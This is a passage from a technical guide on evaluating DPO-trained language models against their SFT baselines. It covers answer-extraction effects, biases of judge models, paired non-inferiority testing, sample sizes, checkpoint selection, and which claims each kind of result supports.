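Li's 3B Instruct model scored 10.69% under strict extraction and 62.9% under flexible extraction, before any further training. The choice of method even reverses the apparent effect of that training:

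| 3B model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| After SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| After DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| After SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |

DPO raised the score by 5.8 points under strict extraction but lowered it by 20 points under flexible extraction. Li's finding that DPO beat its parent model at every size therefore depends on the strict scorer.

The flexible scores suggest that all three methods damaged the model's mathematical ability, but they don't prove it, because flexible extraction also makes mistakes. If a model writes "#### 18" and then adds a remark about 5 apples, strict extraction returns 18 and flexible extraction returns 5. Something like this may have happened at 7B, where SimPO scored 85.8% under strict extraction but only 81.0% under flexible. DPO scored 83.9% under strict and 85.0% under flexible, so which of the two methods scored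 higher depends on the extractor. Reading a sample of the stored outputs would show which extractor was right.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of an apparent improvement can come from the extractor. The study compared models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with the base models they came from. On 500 school science questions, one pair of models produced these results from the same stored outputs:

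| Where the extractor looks for the answer | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only inside the LaTeX answer box, `\boxed{}` | +30.6 points |
| In the box or in an explicit statement (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 |
| In the box first, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The base model usually stated its answer in a sentence, and training taught it to put the answer in the box. Across four pairs of 7B models, Lyu attributed 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics to this change of format. An independent reading of the responses by language models gave a figure of 77%. For a 32B pair trained with a different recipe, the figure was about 2%.

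Those base models had no supervised fine-tuning, so an SFT baseline that already follows the required format should cause less trouble, but it still needs checking. Lyu recommends reporting how often the extractor finds any answer in the baseline's output, and rescoring the stored outputs with a second extractor, so neither model has to run again. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu asked researchers to publish such outputs, after finding that most of the seven reinforcement-learning papers they examined reported scores for their starting models that were well below the official ones.

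### Whether a format break should count

Strict scoring makes sense when software reads the output, because a routing program can't act on a label that doesn't exist, however sensible the label looks. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an answer only if it is both correct and validly formatted. Lenient scoring can also be too generous, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that it "invents points".

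A score that depends on strict formatting can't show what a model is able to do. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes a 4B model that scored 0 out of 200 before supervised training. Spot checks found correct reasoning and answers, but the model didn't reliably finish with the required `ANSWER:` line. Any later gain under that scorer would partly reflect the model learning to write that line.

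It is sensible to report the strict and flexible scores for both models, along with how often each model breaks the format. The strict score should come from the product's own parser, or from a scorer that accepts exactly the same answers. The *scoring and metrics* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, shows how to define strict and flexible scoring for the same task.

Failures on the two scores need different repairs. If a database lookup required the exact text "Item 1", Yuan's model near margin 3 would have broken the product on more than a third of extraction queries, and a small change to the parser would have fixed it. A parser change would not repair the routing task. Recording the type of format break also helps. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) distinguishes, among other types, prose before the JSON and Markdown wrapped around it. A parser could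 strip out either, but a missing field is harder to repair.

The developer should settle the scoring rules before the final run, using pilot outputs from both models with the models' names hidden. Otherwise the developer could easily accept one model's formatting habits and not the other's. If the final run produces an equivalent form that nobody anticipated, the developer should keep the original score and report the revised score beside it.

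### When to use a model as judge

A program scores better than a language model when the correct answer is known and can be compared reliably. A language model can do the narrower job of reading answers that the program may have missed. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a small model reviewed eight answers that had failed strict scoring. It accepted seven, all format mismatches, and rejected the eighth, which gave the wrong figure. Eight answers are far too few to establish an error rate, so Lyu's larger check is more convincing. Its readers saw a question and one response, but not the correct answer or which model wrote the response, and only had to report the answer given. When Lyu's extractor had found an answer, the readers agreed with it 98.6% of the time.

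Often only a judge model can score open-ended tasks such as summarisation. Evaluators should first check that its ratings agree with people's on a sample of the same task, because agreement on other tasks is a poor guide. When Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a set of human preferences about conversation and twentieth on a set labelled for objective correctness.

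The order of the answers can bias a judge's verdict. The most biased judge in that study favoured one position about 69% of the time, so two equally good models could appear to differ widely if one always occupied that position. Asking the judge again doesn't help, because its verdicts were highly consistent across repeated tests.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders and, if the verdict changes, calling it a tie or asking a person to decide. This can produce many ties. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that reversing two summaries of similar length changed the preferred one in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. If 53% of pairs are ties and each counts as half a win, a model that wins all the others has a win rate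 of only 73.5%, so the number of ties belongs in the report. When the judge compared the summaries one criterion at a time, both adding an "equal" option and asking it to reflect before choosing reduced disagreement between the two orders by a combined 44–65%.

Length should be controlled separately. In the same experiments, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons when lengths varied freely, and 57% when all summaries had to be about a tenth as long as the article. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they can include more of the article. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of conversational answers and the judges' verdicts. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-120b as judges, so the effect of length probably depends on the task or the prompt as well as on the judge.

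Cutting the longer answer short before judging may remove its conclusion. Making both models write to a fixed length is fairer, but it tests them under a limit that users may never set. A developer can instead leave the answers unchanged and report two win rates, one for all pairs of answers and one for pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. If the trained model wins only when its answers are longer, the overall win rate is weak evidence of better content.

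## The no-regression check and the claims it permits

Suppose an SFT baseline answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly and the DPO model trained from it answers 390, a drop of 2 percentage points. On another 500 questions from the same source, the drop might vanish or be 4 points. A no-regression check tests whether the true drop is smaller than the tolerance, which is the largest drop the developer will accept. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

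### Testing against a tolerance instead of zero

The most common statistical test checks whether the drop differs from zero. Here it gives a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points about 23% of the time. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", and many readers would conclude that performance had not fallen.

A non-significant difference doesn't show that the DPO model avoided a regression. If it counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to test fewer questions. Suppose the developer had tested only 20 questions, and the DPO model had lost five correct answers and gained two. The p-value would be about 0.25, almost the same as before, but the score would have dropped by 15 points and the data would be compatible with a loss of 37 points.

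*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) defines four tests by where the confidence interval lies, and each supports a different conclusion. In the table, $\Delta$ is the DPO model's true score minus the SFT baseline's, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

| Test | Condition for a pass | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The 95% interval for $\Delta$ excludes 0 | The models differ |
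| Non-inferiority | The one-sided lower bound for $\Delta$ is above $-\delta$ | The DPO model is not worse by more than the tolerance |
| Equivalence | The 90% interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$ | The models differ by less than the tolerance in either direction |
| Superiority | The whole 95% interval is above 0 | The DPO model is better |

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance and one to rule out a gain larger than the tolerance. A no-regression check needs only the test for a loss, because a gain is no reason to reject a model. With a 5-point tolerance, a model that clearly gained 8 points would fail an equivalence test but pass a no-regression check.

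A statistically significant difference can also be within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compares 12 models' scores in the two languages. Four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point tolerance. With a 4-point tolerance, at least one would have failed.

### The paired calculation

Both models answer the same questions, so the calculation should use the difference on each question. Let $d_i$ be −1 if the DPO model lost a correct answer on question $i$, +1 if it gained one, and 0 if nothing changed. The standard error that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for this case is

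$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2},\qquad \bar d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i.$$

Suppose the DPO model lost 40 of the baseline's correct answers and gained 30 new ones. The calculation is then:

$$\bar d=\frac{30-40}{500}=-0.020,\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.140}{500}}\approx 0.0167,$$

$$\text{one-sided 95\% lower bound}=-0.020-1.645\times0.0167\approx-0.0475.$$

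The change is −2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.67 points and a lower bound of −4.75. The DPO model therefore passes with a 5-point tolerance but fails with a 2-point one. If the developer had kept only the two total scores, the standard error would have been 2.58 points and the lower bound −6.2, so the model would have failed with either tolerance.

The result also depends on the significance level. Brom and Weigang test non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.96. The lower bound would then be −5.28, and the model would fail the 5-point tolerance too. Either level is defensible, but the developer has to choose one before seeing the result.

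The formula assumes the questions are independent. If many of them concern the same document, one misreading may make several answers wrong. Miller's version for grouped questions allows for this by adding up the products of differences within each group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. If grouping only doubled the standard error in the worked example, the lower bound would be about −7.5. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for grouped data.

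### How many questions the check needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a test. Adapted to a one-sided check with an 80% chance of passing, it is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,q}{(\delta-\ell)^2},$$

where $q$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is correct and $\ell$ is the true loss. In the worked example, $q$ is 70 out of 500, or 14%.

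| Tolerance | True loss | Changed answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 14% | about 350 |
| 2 points | 0 | 14% | about 2,160 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 14% | about 8,660 |
| 2 points | 0 | 5% | about 770 |

With 500 questions and a 2-point tolerance, a DPO model exactly as good as its baseline would pass only about a third of the time. A developer who can't test on 2,000 questions per task can still run the check, but only with a wider tolerance, and has to report that tolerance with the result.

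If the models sample their answers randomly, collecting several answers to each question will reduce the noise. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Extra answers don't replace new questions, though, because they can't show how the models would do on other questions.

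### When only a few answers change

The calculation above relies on a normal approximation, which can be badly wrong when few answers change. In one of Yuan's eight runs, the model lost three correct tool calls out of 160 and gained none. Three ways of calculating the one-sided 95% lower bound give quite different results, shown here beside an invented case in which no answer changes:

| Method | Three lost, none gained | No answer changed |
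|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −3.6 points | 0 |
| Bonett–Price | −4.1 points | −1.4 points |
| Exact bound on the share lost | −4.8 points | −1.9 points |

When all 160 answers are unchanged, the normal approximation implies that no answer would ever change. The Bonett–Price method avoids this by adding one imaginary lost answer and one imaginary gained answer before the calculation. The exact bound is conservative because it does not account for gains.

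Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions and one model, intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals for paired comparisons on small tests also contained the true difference too rarely. They recommend Bayesian intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with 15 to 100 questions and found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case accuracy than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. For small tests, both papers advise against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed questions.

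In the 500-question example, 70 answers changed, and the Bonett–Price bound is −4.77 instead of −4.75. The choice of method matters mainly when few answers change or the bound is close to the tolerance.

### Variation between questions and between training runs

Using new questions or retraining the model with a different random seed would change the measured score. Yuan calculated a 90% interval for each of these separate sources of error and required both intervals to lie within 5 points of zero.

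| Task | Change | Interval across training runs | Interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON tool calls | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

The tool-calling result passed on the interval across runs and failed on the interval across questions. All eight runs lost a few points, so the interval across runs is narrow. But the runs tended to fail on the same questions. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 lost answers, and one of those five went wrong in seven of the eight runs. Another set of 160 questions might contain more or fewer questions like these, and the interval across questions reflects that uncertainty.

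More training runs would hardly have helped, because even a hundred would leave the interval across questions nearly as wide. Yuan calculated afterwards that an unchanged model would pass the run-level test more than 99% of the time, but that calculation treats the 160 questions as fixed. Adding the variance across runs to the variance across questions, which slightly overstates the total, gives a combined lower bound of about −5.4.

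To claim that one finished checkpoint hasn't regressed, a developer needs only the interval across questions for that checkpoint. Claiming that a training recipe is safe also requires the interval across runs, because the next run could turn out worse. The individual runs lost between 1.88 and 6.25 points on tool calls, so one run could easily have given a misleading impression of the recipe.

The variation between runs of one model can't be assumed to hold for another. Li measured a standard deviation of 0.61 points across DPO runs of a 1.5B model and 2.01 points for a 3B model, although the larger figure comes from only two runs. A spread of exactly zero is suspicious because it can result from a software bug, like the one that made Li's early repeats identical and would have produced a run-level interval of zero width.

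### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance should be based on the consequences of a wrong answer. If a product makes 10,000 tool calls a day, each percentage point lost means 100 more failures a day. If the support staff can handle at most 150 extra failures a day, the tolerance for that task is 1.5 points.

Published tolerances are often less principled. Yuan chose 5 points by judgement and says so. Brom and Weigang use 2 points because their test could not reliably detect anything smaller, and they advise a smaller tolerance where a wrong action has serious consequences. Basing the tolerance on the test's precision is convenient for the evaluator, but a loss affects users just as much when the test is too short to detect it.

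The same loss in points increases errors by a larger proportion when the baseline makes fewer of them. Yuan's SFT baseline got 1.25% of tool calls wrong, so a 5-point loss would raise the error rate to 6.25%, five times as high. On a task where the baseline gets 40% wrong, the same loss would add only an eighth to the errors. A task with a near-perfect baseline therefore usually needs a tighter tolerance, which requires a longer test.

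Small accepted losses can also add up. If each of five successive releases scores 1.5 points lower than the one before, every release passes a 2-point tolerance, but the last is 7.5 points worse than the original. Also comparing each release with a fixed older model would catch this cumulative loss.

Above all, the developer must set the tolerance before seeing the scores. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports that its 3-point tolerance was chosen afterwards. At two model sizes, one test gave an adjusted p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041, so significance at the 5% level depended on the choice of test. A developer who can choose both the tolerance and the test after seeing the scores could turn many borderline failures into passes.

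### Several tasks, and the answers that an average conceals

A model can gain 4 points on each of four tasks, lose 12 on a fifth, and still have a higher average than its baseline. Each task therefore needs its own check, and the model passes only if it passes all of them.

This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If a model has truly regressed on at least one task, it can pass overall only by passing the test for that task, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses the same rule, called an intersection-union test, with a 2-point tolerance for every comparison.

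Requiring a pass on every task raises the chance of rejecting a good model. With five independent tasks and an 80% chance of passing each, an unchanged model passes all five only 33% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all five, it needs a 95.6% chance of passing each. With a 2-point tolerance and 14% changed answers, that takes about 3,940 questions per task instead of 2,160.

Claims of improvement do need a correction when a developer tests many tasks or methods and reports whichever improved, because each extra test is another chance of a lucky result. Li compared 19 variants of DPO with the original and therefore required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of 0.05. The best variant, ORPO, led by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, so Li did not count it as a significant improvement. Li also describes the gains from changing the loss as negligible, but that doesn't follow, because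 a 4.1-point lead that fails a strict test for a difference is not evidence that the methods are equivalent.

Even within one task, the net change can hide losses. In the worked example, the score fell by ten answers, but the model got wrong 40 answers that the baseline had got right, a tenth of the baseline's correct answers. A user who relied on one of those 40 would notice. Yuan's extraction task passed comfortably but had 22 losses and 15 gains over the eight runs.

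Developers should therefore report the counts of lost and gained answers with the score, and read the lost answers for a pattern. A separate limit on failures makes sense for answers that must never go wrong, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Even zero failures in 300 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

### Choosing the checkpoint

A training run usually leaves several saved checkpoints, and the rule for choosing among them can decide whether the model passes. Yuan always evaluated the final step. The average scores at the saved checkpoints show what other rules would have chosen:

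| Selection rule | Choice | Extraction | JSON tool calls | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reward margin | Step 180 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| Best tool-calling score after DPO | Step 180 | 97.0% | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| Best average over the three tasks after DPO | Step 20 | 98.8% | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Best average, with the SFT baseline included | Step 0 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% |

Selecting by tool-calling score alone gives the same checkpoint as selecting by margin, even though the tool-calling score measures real task performance, so the selection rule has to include the off-target tasks. The SFT baseline should also stay among the candidates, because sometimes no checkpoint from the preference run is better.

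Preference accuracy is no safer than the margin, since either would have picked the configuration that Tang calls catastrophic.

Task scores are the better guide, but their advantage can be small when training is stable. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared selection rules on 60 supervised runs in mathematics. Selecting by the accuracy of generated answers beat selecting by validation loss by 0.71 points. Its gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. They call this gain unresolved, although the interval makes an average gain of even half a point unlikely. Their runs involved no preference training. Selection should matter more in a run like Yuan's, where routing scores differed by more than 20 points between checkpoints.

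It is also better to finish training before choosing a checkpoint. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, studied image and tabular classifiers and found no rule that was best in every case. When every checkpoint was available, selecting by the target score often worked at least as well as selecting by loss. It worked less well when the same score also decided when to stop training. A temporary dip in the score can end a run early, and scores in Yuan's runs dipped and partly recovered.

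Choosing the best of several scores also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose five checkpoints have each lost exactly as much as the tolerance allows, and their measurement errors are independent. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is 23%, rising to 56% with 16 checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run tend to make similar errors, so the real increase is usually smaller, but it is still avoidable.

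Chang and colleagues describe a way to measure the bias from choosing a checkpoint by its test results. They split the test questions in half, choose a checkpoint using one half, and compare its apparent gain on both halves. A separate final test set avoids the bias, provided the developer runs the chosen checkpoint and the SFT baseline on it only once.

### The decision procedure

1. Choose the SFT baseline, and fix the prompts, decoding settings and scoring rules for both models.
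2. Name the target task that DPO should improve and the other tasks that it must not damage. For each, write down the tolerance, the confidence level and the number of questions.
3. Train to a planned length and save checkpoints along the way.
4. On the selection set, discard any checkpoint that has lost more than the tolerance on any task. From the rest, including the SFT baseline, take the one with the best target score. If that is the SFT baseline, stop and keep it.
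5. Run the chosen checkpoint and the SFT baseline on the final set. Count the lost and gained answers on every task and calculate the paired intervals.
6. Check every task except the target for non-inferiority.
7. Check the target task for superiority.
8. Make only the claim that the results support.

| Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The reward margin rose on the training pairs | The model fits those pairs |
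| Preference accuracy rose on held-out pairs | The model ranks new pairs of the same kind better |
| The win rate against the SFT baseline is reliably above 50% | This judge prefers the model's answers on these prompts |
| Every task, including the target, is within its tolerance | No measured regression |
| The target task is superior, but other tasks are untested or inconclusive | Better at the target task, with unknown effects elsewhere |
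| The target task is superior and all others are within tolerance | Improved capability without measured regression |

"Measured" is there because the check covers only the tasks in the suite.

The claim about win rate includes the judge's name because a reliable result from a language model doesn't establish what people would prefer. Arawjo simulated studies that ran ordinary significance tests on a judge model's scores, and found too many false positives. With ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false positive was often greatest when the judge's ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's. This is likely because a consistent judge with a slight bias gives very precise estimates of the wrong value. Arawjo proposes having people label a random sample of the answers, using those labels to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the overall result. A developer who has done this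 can make a claim about what people prefer, rather than only what the judge prefers.

### After a fail or an inconclusive result

A model can fail the no-regression check because it has clearly regressed or because the test was too imprecise to tell. Yuan's routing result is a clear regression, since both intervals lie entirely below −5. The tool-calling result is inconclusive, because −5 lies inside the interval across questions. The model got worse at tool calls, but the true loss could be on either side of the tolerance. The worked example is also inconclusive at a 2-point tolerance, since its 90% interval runs from −4.75 to +0.75.

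After a clear regression, the developer should keep the SFT baseline by default. The lost answers may point to a repair, such as changing the parser to accept a harmless format, adding examples of the damaged task, shortening the run or using a different loss. The developer should also try further supervised training on the chosen answers, which may bring the same gain with less damage. After any of these changes, the model has to go through the whole check again, because fixing one task can damage another.

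After an inconclusive result, researchers can run a larger test or make a weaker claim. The planning formula helps them decide whether a larger test is worthwhile. In the worked example, the 2-point check needs about 8,660 questions if the true loss is 1 point, but if the true loss is 2 points, no number of questions will give the model a good chance of passing. Widening the tolerance after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting one.

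If a developer keeps adding questions until the model passes, or tests one repaired model after another on the same final set, a bad model has several chances to pass by luck. With three independent attempts at the 5% level, a model exactly at the tolerance has a 14% chance of passing at least once. Using a fresh final set for each attempt keeps the tests independent but doesn't remove the extra chances. Planning for at most three attempts and testing each at the 1.67% level keeps the total risk of such a model passing to 5%.

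### When a loss is worth accepting

One objection to such a strict gate is that it would block useful models. Suppose a DPO model gains 6 percentage points of accuracy on a task that makes up 90% of a product's requests and loses 8 points on a task that makes up the other 10%. Its accuracy over all requests rises by 4.6 points, so rejecting it because of the smaller task seems unreasonable.

The objection is right about releases, but it doesn't affect the claim. The developer can release the model and report both numbers, as long as nobody describes the result as an improvement without regression. When Brom and Weigang compare methods by cost, they similarly call a saving clean if nothing else got measurably worse, and a trade-off otherwise.

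The value of a trade-off depends on how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. If an error on the smaller task is ten times as serious, the example changes from a gain of 4.6 to a loss of 2.6 ordinary errors per hundred requests. The developer should decide how heavily to weight each task's errors before the final test, as with the tolerance. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss whichever task got worse as unimportant.

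A loss on one task matters more when other tasks depend on it. If a product must route a query correctly before it can make the right tool call, Yuan's average scores imply that end-to-end success would fall from 93% to 61%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. Counting routing as one task among three would greatly understate that damage. Safety failures are also poorly suited to averaging, because they may harm different people from those who benefit from the better answers.

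A developer can sometimes avoid the trade-off by keeping both models. Yuan trained only small adapters, so one copy of the underlying model could run with the SFT adapter for routing and the DPO adapter for whichever task DPO had improved. The no-regression check would then apply to the combined system, including the component that chooses the adapter for each request.
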